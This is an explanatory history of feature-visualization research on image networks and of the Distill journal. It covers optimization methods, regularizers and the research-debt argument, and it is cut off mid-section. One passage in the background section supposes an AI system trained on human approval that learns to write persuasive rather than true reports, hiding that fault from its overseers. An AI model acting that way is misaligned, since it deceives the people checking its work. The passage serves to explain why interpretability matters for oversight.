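# Safety motivations behind feature visualization and Distill-era interpretability, 2015 to 2019

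## Background: image networks, the researchers and the safety debate

Feature visualization is a technique for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to by making an image that strongly activates that part. A small group of researchers developed it for image-recognition networks between 2015 and 2019, first at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and later partly at OpenAI. Much of the work appeared in Distill, an online journal that some of them had founded. By 2019, the group's best-known member, Chris Olah, saw this kind of research as a way to make advanced AI safe. Whether pictures of dog snouts and car bodies can help do that depends partly on what image networks are and partly on what "safe" means.

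### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The photograph enters as three numbers per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The labels here come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose best-known version has 1,000 classes, including "Labrador retriever", "fireboat" and "frying pan". The network turns pixels into scores through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before it. Engineers show the network millions of labelled examples and gradually adjust its parameters until it produces the right labels, rather than writing the rules for these computations themselves, as Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka explained in *Inceptionism* (2015).

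Nearly all of this work used a single network, InceptionV1, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition. *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as GoogLeNet, a network 22 layers deep. The visualization articles divide it into coarser blocks, which run from input to output and have names such as mixed3a, mixed4c and mixed5b. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) chose it for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not yet know why. Clear pictures from InceptionV1 are therefore weak evidence about networks in general.

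A neuron is one unit of a network. It produces a single number, its activation, which measures how strongly it fires. Networks for images run the same detector at every position in the picture, and all the copies of one detector together make up a channel. Suppose a channel responds to floppy ears. One of its neurons covers a patch at the top left of the photograph, its neighbour covers the next, overlapping patch, and so on across the image, with identical weights each time. (The articles themselves are loose about this and often write "neuron" for the whole channel.)

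A layer's activations form a block of numbers, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. One channel's values across all positions form a map of where that detector fired. An activation vector contains the values of all the channels at one position, and so lists everything the layer detected there. Such a vector may have 512 entries, and each detector runs at hundreds of positions, so one photograph produces tens of thousands of numbers in a single layer.

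The detectors respond to different things at different depths in the network. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives the order as edges, textures, patterns, and then parts of objects. Neurons near the end of the network may respond to whole buildings or trees.

The last step turns the final layer's activations into scores. For each class the network multiplies the activations by a set of weights and adds up the results, and the total is the class's logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat it as the evidence for a class, as distinct from the probability that the class is correct given all the evidence. A function called the softmax converts the one into the other. If $l_k$ is the logit of class $k$, its probability is

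$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and under 1%. If the second logit falls from 3 to 1, the first class's probability rises to about 98%, although the evidence for that class has not changed. The logit is therefore usually a better guide than the probability to what counts as evidence for "Labrador retriever" in a network.

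### Why people called it a black box

The term "black box" is misleading because anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can read every weight in it and record every activation. The difficulty is that the person reading these numbers cannot interpret them. In the Google blog post that announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) gave the example of asking which neurons fired and getting an answer like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which does not help even an expert.

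Neural networks are hard to understand because of how they are trained. Carter (2019) wrote in Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* that automated training supplies essential details of these systems, so there is no designer to ask about them. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* contrasted neural networks with ordinary software. Before deploying a critical program, engineers can review the paths through its code, or even prove mathematically that it meets its specification (formal verification). They could do much less of this for a neural network.

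Researchers could test an image network by feeding it photographs and counting its errors to get an accuracy figure. But a network can classify every test photograph correctly for a reason that fails on a new one. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) observes that most neural network research relied on this kind of testing, and that accuracy figures describe a network's behaviour in specific situations but give little idea of the reasons for it.

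Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the later field, compare the situation to psychology in its behaviourist period, when researchers studied what went in and what came out because they had no tools for looking at anything else. "Mechanistic interpretability" is the current name for the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network, and the Distill articles are among its ancestors. (Interpretability by itself is the broader field of making networks understandable to people.)

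### The people and the dates

On June 18, 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, software engineers at Google, and Olah, then an intern there, published a blog post with pictures of clouds turned into animals and rocks turned into buildings. They made these by using a trained network to exaggerate whatever it detected in a photograph. Two weeks later they released the code, which they described in *DeepDream* (2015). The release set off what Olah and Satyanarayan later called "a small art movement".

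According to the *Fortune* profile *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Olah left the University of Toronto after about a year, and in 2012 he received $100,000 from the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue projects outside university. He joined Google Brain in 2015 and rose from intern to research scientist. In 2016 he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which discusses accidents that machine-learning systems might cause and research that could prevent them. He was therefore publishing on safety before the main visualization articles came out, though this does not establish that safety was his reason for making the visualizations.

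Olah started Distill in 2017 to reduce what he calls "research debt", as he explained in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. Distill published *Feature Visualization* on November 7, 2017, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* on March 6, 2018. The second article's acknowledgments thank, among others, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for conversations "on the relationship of interpretability to safety".

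Olah moved to OpenAI soon afterwards, in 2018 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That date is consistent with Google's post of March 6, 2018, which lists him as a research scientist at Google Brain, and with his writing for OpenAI a year later. At OpenAI he led the interpretability group, known as the Clarity team. He continued to collaborate with researchers at Google, including on the article on activation atlases, which are maps of the features a network has learned. It came out in Distill on March 6, 2019. In OpenAI's announcement of the atlases, Olah and Ludwig Schubert thanked their co-authors at Google, Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson.

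Later in 2019 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wrote *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the fullest statement from the period of how understanding networks might make AI safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can match people across most intellectual work. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, but he warned that it gave his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. He also said that Olah wanted to credit his colleagues on the Clarity team and at other organizations. Olah led the OpenAI team until December 2020 and then co-founded Anthropic.

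### Curiosity, trust and safety

These researchers often gave several reasons together for wanting to see inside a network. Distinguishing the reasons matters because a result that serves one may be nearly useless for another.

Curiosity is the simplest reason to study these networks. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah pointed out that no one knows how to directly write a program that classifies images, yet a trained network does it. If an alien organism that could do such things landed on Earth, he said, biologists would fight each other for the right to study it. This reason applies whether or not the networks are dangerous. On this view, a true discovery about a small part of one network is a success even if nobody ever uses it.

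Trust in a single decision is a more practical matter. If a classifier reports a tumour in a scan, the doctor needs to know what in the scan led to that result so that she can decide whether to believe it. She does not need a theory of the network to do this. Attribution addresses this need by estimating how much each part of the input, or each internal part of the network, contributed to an output. Bereska and Gavves list its uses as validating decisions, compliance, trust and the detection of bias. The stakes may be high for the patient, but the system already exists, does one job and is used with a person present.

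The third reason concerns future systems more capable than today's. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. This is difficult because training rewards whatever the designers manage to measure. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that most models of the time optimized simple objectives that were easy to describe, whereas much of what people want is subtle and hard to express mathematically. One remedy is to train on people's judgments of what the system does, but people can only penalize faults they can see.

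Suppose people train a system to write research reports by rewarding the reports they find convincing. They want true reports but may get reports that are merely persuasive, and every report they are able to check may be both. Oversight means people checking and correcting what an AI system does and why it does it. An overseer who only reads the reports cannot tell whether the system has learned to write true reports or persuasive ones until it is too late, but might be able to tell by seeing how the system arrived at them.

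This overseer needs far more from interpretability than the doctor does. Her search has to find faults that nobody suspected, in a system that may have learned to look good to its judges, and it has to keep working as systems improve. Understanding a handful of neurons well would please the curious researcher but barely help the overseer. The aims overlap in practice, since a tool that exposes a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant background detail could interest all three people. OpenAI's announcement of the atlases combined two of the aims. Olah and Schubert wrote there that understanding networks was not "solely a question of scientific curiosity", because without that understanding, networks were hard to audit and, where the stakes were high, hard to make safe.

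InceptionV1 labels photographs and does not plan or act, so there is little room for misalignment beyond getting a label wrong. This makes it an odd starting point for work on safety. Anyone who presents pictures of its neurons as safety research must also argue that the methods, or at least the habits of understanding, will carry over to systems that act in the world.

Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had no very confident view of what the safety problem was. He said that theorizing about it in advance could easily lead people astray, and that he preferred to study real systems and find out how they might be unsafe. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, one of the biggest differences between him and many others in the AI safety community was that he thought very strong interpretability was possible at all.

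## How feature visualization works

In feature visualization, engineers keep a network's weights fixed and adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. This reverses training, in which they adjust the weights and leave the images unchanged.

The idea is older than InceptionV1. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) as "activation maximization", a name that is still common. They tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural photographs. Later researchers kept the core method and worked mostly on making the pictures legible.

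### Noise, gradient, repeat

The procedure starts with an image of random noise. Suppose the network is CaffeNet, a minor variant of the AlexNet classifier that researchers used for much of the early work. Its input images are 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 154,587 numbers. The network processes the noise, and the chosen neuron produces some small activation.

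The next step is to compute the gradient. For each of those numbers, it gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that number alone went up a little. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight adjustments in training, delivers all 154,587 rates in a single backward pass. The program then moves each number a short distance in the direction that raises the activation, feeds the changed image back into the network and repeats the process. If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a(x)$ the activation and $\epsilon$ the step size, then

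$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The simplest case is a neuron in the first layer, whose input is a weighted sum of the pixels, $a(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ at every step, so the image drifts towards a picture of the weights themselves. That is the right answer, since this neuron responds most to a pattern that matches its weights. But the process never ends, because doubling the contrast doubles the activation. Erhan and colleagues therefore held the overall size of the image at a fixed value $\rho$, rescaling it after every step, and looked for

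$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x)$$

For a neuron deeper in the network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search may stop at an image that is only better than similar images, not the best overall. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images for each neuron and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. They also tested each pattern on other neurons in the layer and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the neuron they came from.

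### What to maximize

Any quantity the network computes can replace $a(x)$. *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices, shown in the table. In the table, $h_{x,y,z}$ is the activation of channel $z$ at position $(x,y)$, $l_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability of that class.

| Objective | Quantity to maximize | What the picture is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $h_{x,y,z}$ | What the detector responds to at one position |
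| Channel | $\sum_{x,y} h_{x,y,z}$ | What the detector responds to anywhere in the image |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{x,y,z} h_{x,y,z}^2$ | Whatever the layer already detects in the starting image |
| Class logit | $l_k$ | What counts as evidence for a class |
| Class probability | $p_k$ | What makes a class likely compared with the others |

Most of the pictures in the article come from the channel objective.

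DeepDream produced its 2015 pictures by changing an image to increase the squares of neuron activations. The derivative of $h^2$ is $2h$ times the derivative of $h$, so the neurons that already fire hardest have the most influence on the next change to the image. When the starting image is a photograph instead of noise, this produces what Mordvintsev and colleagues described as a feedback loop. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird changes to look more like one, the bird detectors fire harder on the next pass, and eventually a detailed bird appears in the sky. Lower layers add strokes and simple ornament, and higher layers add whole objects. One network had trained mostly on pictures of animals, so it added animals. The team also ran the procedure repeatedly on its own output, zooming in a little each time, which gave an endless stream of new scenes even when the first image was noise.

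To visualize a whole class, researchers had to choose between maximizing its logit and maximizing its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman chose the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which they believed was the first work to apply the method to ImageNet classifiers of this type. They argued that a program can raise the probability of "goose" just by removing evidence for every other class, and the images they got by maximizing probabilities were less distinct.

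There is another possible explanation, which is that the softmax makes the search harder. The gradient of a probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k\left(\frac{\partial l_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial l_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

If the 1,000 classes are about equally likely when the image is still noise, the factor $p_k$ in the gradient is about 0.001, so the gradient almost vanishes. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes that factor. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, reports that this works well, but *Feature Visualization* found a similar trick no better than using raw probabilities. The choice matters because a picture that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too, as the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is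 distinctive about the hartebeest class.

### Why the plain version produces noise

Run exactly as described, the procedure fails on a modern image classifier. The activation climbs, but the image is a mass of fine, garish speckle. In the survey's example, CaffeNet classifies such an image as "bell pepper" and no person could say what it depicts. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, called these images collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and repeated motifs with no overall arrangement. ("High-frequency" means that the values change sharply from one pixel to the next.)

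Feature visualizations are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered so slightly that people see no difference but the network mislabels them. In one well-known case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a school bus an "ostrich". The textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out that both techniques increase a unit's activation and differ mainly in the starting image, which is a real photograph for adversarial examples and usually noise for feature visualization. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that it was easy to make unrecognizable images that leading networks labelled with 99.99% confidence.

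The number of pixels is part of the explanation. For small changes to the image, a network behaves almost like a weighted sum of its inputs, as Yosinski and colleagues noted from earlier work on adversarial examples. If a program changes each of 154,587 pixel values by a tiny amount, always in the direction that increases the sum, the total change can be large while the image still looks like static. Natural photographs almost never line up with the weights in this way, but an unrestricted search over images will find ones that do.

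The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Some layers move their detectors across the image two pixels at a time or keep only the largest value in each small block. On the backward pass, these layers give some pixels larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern that builds up in the image with each step. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important cause but says that nobody fully understands the noise. It also reports that if the optimization runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects tends to appear beneath the noise.

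### Penalties, jolts and learned generators

The remedy is to steer the search towards images that look more like photographs. In its general form, the problem becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where the regularizer $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural by some measure. Simonyan and colleagues used $R(x) = \lambda\|x\|^2$, which discourages extreme pixel values, and got faintly recognizable geese and dumbbells. Yosinski and colleagues did without an explicit penalty and alternated two operations, a step up the gradient and a step that makes the image slightly more regular, for instance by blurring it. This is more flexible, because an operation like that does not have to correspond to any formula for $R$.

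Blurring is one way of penalizing high frequencies. A more direct way is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used it for a related task, reconstructing a photograph from the activations it had caused. Their penalty is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

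The exponent $\beta$ determines how strongly the penalty discourages sharp edges. Suppose a row of pixels goes from black (0) to white (1). If it does so in a single jump, the penalty is 1 for any $\beta$. If it does so in four steps of 0.25, the penalty is still 1 with $\beta = 1$ but only 0.25 with $\beta = 2$, so $\beta = 2$ favours gradual transitions. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$ left isolated spikes in their reconstructions and that $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but washed out the picture. Penalties on high frequencies generally have this problem, because real edges are sharp changes too and the penalty suppresses them along with the noise.

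Random transformations avoid some of this. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount. The speckle depends on exact alignment between pixels and weights, so a shift of a pixel or two ruins it but leaves a dog's ear recognizable. Over many steps, the features that survive these changes build up and the rest cancel out. DeepDream work in 2015 introduced this kind of jitter, and most later versions adopted it.

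A more ambitious approach is to train a second network to paint realistic images and let the search choose only among its paintings. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that turns a code $y$ of 4,096 numbers into an image, and optimized the code in place of the pixels:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \big(a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\big)$$

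The results were very realistic. This method could produce a coherent object, while earlier ones scattered fragments of bell pepper over the frame. It worked best on CaffeNet, the network the generator had learned to invert. Quality fell as architectures differed more from CaffeNet's, and it fell less for InceptionV1 than for ResNet, a 50-layer network.

With a generator this good, the realism in the pictures may come from the generator rather than the network. The 2019 survey describes a test of this, in which Nguyen and colleagues trained a CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels and then visualized its neurons with the same kind of generator. The pictures came out in the wrong colours. Since the generator had been shaped by ordinary photographs, this showed that the pictures reflected at least what the network had learned about colour. Nguyen and colleagues still warned that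 with a powerful generator, it can be unclear whether a given feature of the picture comes from the generator or the network.

### Changing the coordinates

*Feature Visualization* describes its largest technical contribution as a different way of taking the optimization steps. Mordvintsev had already discovered that balancing the frequencies in the gradient dramatically changed the pictures. Olah worked out that this amounted to ordinary gradient ascent in another coordinate system, and the two tried several versions.

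Any image can be written as a sum of waves, called its Fourier representation. Slow waves make up broad patches of light and dark, and fast waves make up fine detail. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the slow waves carry most of the energy. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the program adjust the strengths of the waves, scaled so that slow and fast waves have equal energy in typical images. They did the same for colour, since red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together.

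The effect follows from a line of algebra. Let $z$ be the new coordinates and $A$ the matrix that converts them to pixels, so that $x = Az$, and let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $A^\top g$. A step of size $\epsilon$ in $z$ therefore changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon\,AA^\top g$$

whereas the plain method changes it by $\epsilon g$. If $A$ multiplies a slow wave by 10 and a fast one by 1, the slow wave moves 100 times as far for the same gradient. Broad shapes appear early and speckle accumulates slowly. Mathematicians call this preconditioning. Unlike a penalty, it leaves the objective untouched, so the best possible image is the same as before. It can only alter which of the many local peaks the search climbs, and how quickly.

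It was unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up optimization or also acts as a regularizer. With plain gradient steps, the images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that preconditioning mostly saves time. But it also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other regularizer was off.

The article's pictures combine the new coordinates with random transformations. The program takes 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step it

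1. pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges;
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels;
3. rescales it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
4. rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
5. shifts it again, by up to 8 pixels; and
6. crops the padding.

Only the colour statistics in this list come from a database of photographs, and the method uses no generator. In March 2018, Google released the code as a library called Lucid alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, with notebooks that let anyone reproduce that article's pictures by clicking a button.

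### The dog head that was fur

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, but an optimized picture shows only one input that excites the neuron very strongly. Starting again from different noise does not help much, because the search usually ends in a similar place. This consistency is a drawback for such neurons, although in 2009 it had been an encouraging sign that the method was reliable.

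Earlier researchers dealt with this by starting the search from different photographs. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, sorted training images into groups and began from the average of each group. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimized several pictures at once and added a reward for making them different, the diversity term. It borrows a measure of visual style from research on copying the style of one painting to another image. For each picture, the program computes a table (the Gram matrix) that records how strongly each pair of channels fires together:

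$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} h_{x,y,i}\,h_{x,y,j}$$

Because the sum runs over all positions, moving an object from the left of the picture to the right makes almost no difference to $G$. Changing its texture does. The diversity term compares the tables of every two pictures $a$ and $b$, written out as vectors:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

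The fraction is 1 when two pictures have the same proportions of everything and smaller when the proportions differ, so maximizing $C$ along with the activation makes the pictures less alike.

Unit 143 of layer mixed4a shows why this matters. Its ordinary visualization has two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but all of them have the texture of fur. The researchers then looked at photographs that activate the unit and found that it broadly responds to fur. One photograph was of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

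The first picture did excite the neuron, but the obvious reading of it was wrong. A better reading emerged only from a second set of pictures and had to be checked against real photographs. The diversity term can also mislead, because pressure to make the pictures different sometimes introduces things unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes, and may split a category unnaturally. For a unit that responds to balls, the ideal result would show footballs in one picture and golf balls in another, but the term does not guarantee this. Some units responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so no single description of them would have been right.

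### Why not look through the photographs?

A much simpler way to study a neuron than optimization is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate it most. These are real images, and the set can also show what activates the neuron weakly. The argument for optimization is that it separates what causes the neuron to fire from what merely tends to be present when it does.

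If the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron all show a lawn mower on grass, the neuron could be responding to the mower, the grass or both. An image synthesized from noise contains grass only if something in the optimization favoured grass. When Nguyen and colleagues synthesized an image for the "lawn mower" class and grass appeared in it, they took this as better evidence that the network relied on the grass. Mordvintsev and colleagues similarly found that their images for the dumbbell class included muscular arms, possibly because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. In both cases, the synthesized images showed that the network had learned to detect something that appeared alongside the object in the training photographs.

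In the best example, synthetic images led to a specific prediction about a network's behaviour, which researchers confirmed on a real photograph. The survey describes an attempt to synthesize images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images contained branches but no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

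Looking only at the photographs that excite a channel most can also hide other things it responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a CaffeNet channel whose nine strongest photographs all show dogs' faces, but the optimized pictures partly reveal that it also responds to flowers. Optimization is also more flexible, since a researcher can optimize an image to excite two neurons at once. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows a series of images that changes smoothly from an artistic pattern to a lizard's eye.

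Even so, the fur example depended on photographs, and *Feature Visualization* recommends checking predictions against them. The advantage of optimization is also smaller in practice than in theory, because every method that gives readable pictures restricts the search in some way.

### What the regularizer adds

*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a spectrum by how strongly they regularize the image. At one end, optimization without regularization produces an adversarial pattern. This pattern comes entirely from the network, but a person can learn almost nothing from it. At the other end, the only permitted images are the photographs in the dataset, with all their accidental correlations. Penalties, random transformations and learned generators lie in between, in roughly that order.

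There is a precise sense in which a regularizer is an assumption about the world. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of meeting image $x$ among natural images, and give extra weight to those that excite the neuron, so that the new probability is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$, where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the extra weight. The most probable image under this rule is the one that maximizes $\beta a(x) + \log p(x)$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives back $a(x) - R(x)$, with

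$$R(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$$

Choosing a penalty means making an assumption about what natural images look like. Simonyan's squared penalty corresponds to the assumption that every pixel varies independently around grey, and total variation to the assumption that images are made of smooth patches. Both assumptions are false, and their errors appear in the picture along with whatever the neuron detects. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" for this reason, because people add it before they start to interpret.

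The choice of recipe also influences the images. An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that the program adjusts the image to excite the neuron, while the researchers adjust the program until its images make sense to them. On this view, legible pictures cannot show that networks learn legible features, since researchers discarded the settings that gave illegible ones. In the 2016 generator paper, Nguyen and colleagues reported that they kept the settings that produced the best-looking images and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. The essay adds that nobody has proved the suppressed high frequencies irrelevant to how classifiers handle real photographs. That seems a fair objection to treating the pictures as proof, but it has less force against treating them as hypotheses, as the researchers did with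 unit 143.

Newer methods mostly fall along the same spectrum. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes the older approach as reliant on tricks and hard to scale to deeper networks. It keeps the strength of each wave constant and changes only how the waves line up, to keep the picture close to natural images. *VITAL* (2025) matches the activations inside the network to those that real photographs cause, and reports two user studies in which people found its pictures easier to interpret. *SALVE* (2025) still uses the older recipe, starting from noise and applying total variation, a squared penalty and random transformations, though its targets are combinations of neurons that a second network has picked out.

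Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, list "regularization artifact" as a bias of the whole family, from the 2017 method to *VITAL*. They propose drawing many images from the weighted distribution $p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$ instead of searching for a single best one. This requires a good approximation of $p(x)$, which they get from a diffusion model, an image generator trained on photographs.

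## Distill and the argument from research debt

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published their method for making legible pictures in Distill, a journal less than eight months old. Olah and Shan Carter, a software engineer at Google Brain, had launched it on March 20, 2017, to publish articles that explain machine learning unusually well. The reasons they gave that spring were about how researchers communicate. A funder, and then Hubinger in 2019, wrote down the argument that such a journal might also help make AI safe.

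### The arithmetic of explaining

Olah and Carter set out their case in *Research Debt* (2017), two days after Distill launched. They modelled the term on technical debt, programmers' name for the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. Researchers run up a similar debt when they publish a result and move on before anyone has explained it properly.

Poor explanation is only the most obvious form of this debt. Ideas also stay undigested, as rough as when their discoverers first wrote them down, even if a few specialists privately have a much better version. Bad notation and bad abstractions can persist for generations. The essay cites Hartl's *Tau Manifesto*, which argues that the basic constant of the circle should be 2π rather than π. Another form is noise, which makes following a field exhausting because most papers are hard to read.

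The main concept in the essay is interpretive labor, the effort that goes into explaining an idea and into understanding it. A writer who puts in more of this effort can spare the readers some of theirs. But the writer explains once, whereas every reader has to do the understanding separately. If explaining takes $a$ hours and understanding takes $b$ hours per reader, the total for $N$ readers is

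$$T = a + bN$$

Suppose a researcher writes up a result in 10 hours, and each reader then needs 5 hours to understand it. With another 50 hours of work on the diagrams and wording, she could cut each reader's time to 1 hour. For $N$ readers, the total time is $10 + 5N$ hours for the quick version and $60 + N$ for the careful one. With 10 readers the quick version takes less time, at 60 hours against 70. With 1,000 readers it takes 5,010 hours against 1,060. Olah's blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader of a post one second would save about 28 hours in total.

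The same trade-off limits the size of a field. If each of $N$ researchers writes one paper and reads everyone else's, each spends $a + b(N-1)$ hours. Someone with 200 hours a year for this can keep up with a field of 39 people if they all write quickly, or 141 if they all write carefully. Beyond that, people specialize, which Olah and Carter regarded as a defence mechanism.

In the example, the writer puts in the extra 50 hours and strangers get nearly all the savings. This fits Olah and Carter's explanation of why so few researchers do such work. They thought researchers were held back more by the time explaining took away from getting results than by a wish for their work to look difficult, which they doubted drove many good researchers. Plenty of people wanted to be "research distillers", but they had no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models, because colleagues did not count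 the work as a real contribution.

A good explanation can be valuable without being research. Olah and Carter also argued, however, that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much insight as the original discovery. The journal's editors later gave an example in *Distill Update 2018*. While building an interactive diagram for an article on momentum, a method that speeds up gradient descent, Gabriel Goh found gaps in his own understanding of the mathematics. This is a single case, chosen by the people who published the article, but it is relevant evidence that explaining an idea can be part of research.

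The formula is also an argument against explaining every paper this well. If a paper has only five or six readers, the extra 50 hours are wasted. Distill's editors remarked in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that thousands of papers have an audience of a handful of researchers.

### A journal with all the trappings

Olah had a personal stake in the argument. In a blog post on the day of the launch, Olah (2017) admitted to a lot of insecurity about his work. He thought his main contribution was "knowing how to draw in addition to understanding machine learning". Readers had opened his articles more than two million times, and most had taken him 50 to 200 hours to write, yet the work often felt illegitimate to him, and he wanted a venue that would make it legitimate. He also wanted neutral ground for collaborations, since a personal blog gives its owner most of the credit and a company's blog excludes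 people who work elsewhere.

Google (Carter and Olah, 2017), OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017), the AI laboratory DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017) and the start-up investor Y Combinator (Nielsen, 2017) all announced Distill's launch on the same day. Carter and Olah were the founding editors, and Karpathy, Mohamed and Nielsen joined the steering committee. Distill was independent of all four organizations, and its editors were unpaid volunteers.

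Distill's articles were web pages, so their figures could be interactive. In one, hovering over a diagram of a neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory, shows which old memory values the machine attends to as it computes new ones. Nielsen hoped that readers would eventually change models and test hypotheses inside the article. Some articles came close by linking each figure to a notebook that ran its code in the browser. By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened one of these notebooks, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles that linked to them.

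In other respects, the editors made Distill look as much like an ordinary journal as they could. Articles had the standard identifiers and appeared in Google Scholar. Distill's rules excluded articles substantially the same as papers published elsewhere, so that nobody would mistake an article for the blog post accompanying a "real" paper. Reviewers judged how well an article communicated, its scientific integrity, and whether it advanced the research community's discussion. They wrote their comments on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Distill made the comments public when it published the article.

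A separate prize was open to good explanations published anywhere. Distill set each award at about $10,000, from an endowment of $125,000 contributed by Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The organizers meant to choose the first winners by the end of February 2018. They received 59 submissions, several of which were lecture series many hours long. They had no good process for judging these, and by August they had still not awarded a prize.

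By then the journal had published 12 papers and had over a million readers. Its papers had been cited 23 times each on average, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals, though the editors admitted that its small size made the comparison flattering. *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, counted 21 Google employees among 26 authors and noted how many of the articles had an editor as co-author. The count supports a charge of insularity, though it does not show that the articles were bad. The journal was also meant to create careers for explainers, but most of the people it published already had jobs at Google.

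### What the founders wrote in 2017, and the account of 2019

None of the four launch announcements mentions AI safety, and neither does "Research Debt" or Olah's blog post. Nielsen came closest, remarking at the end that he had left out Distill's connections to "humane AI". Olah's omission is a little surprising, since he had already co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and was open about unusual commitments in the same blog post, where he declared his strong feelings about animal welfare.

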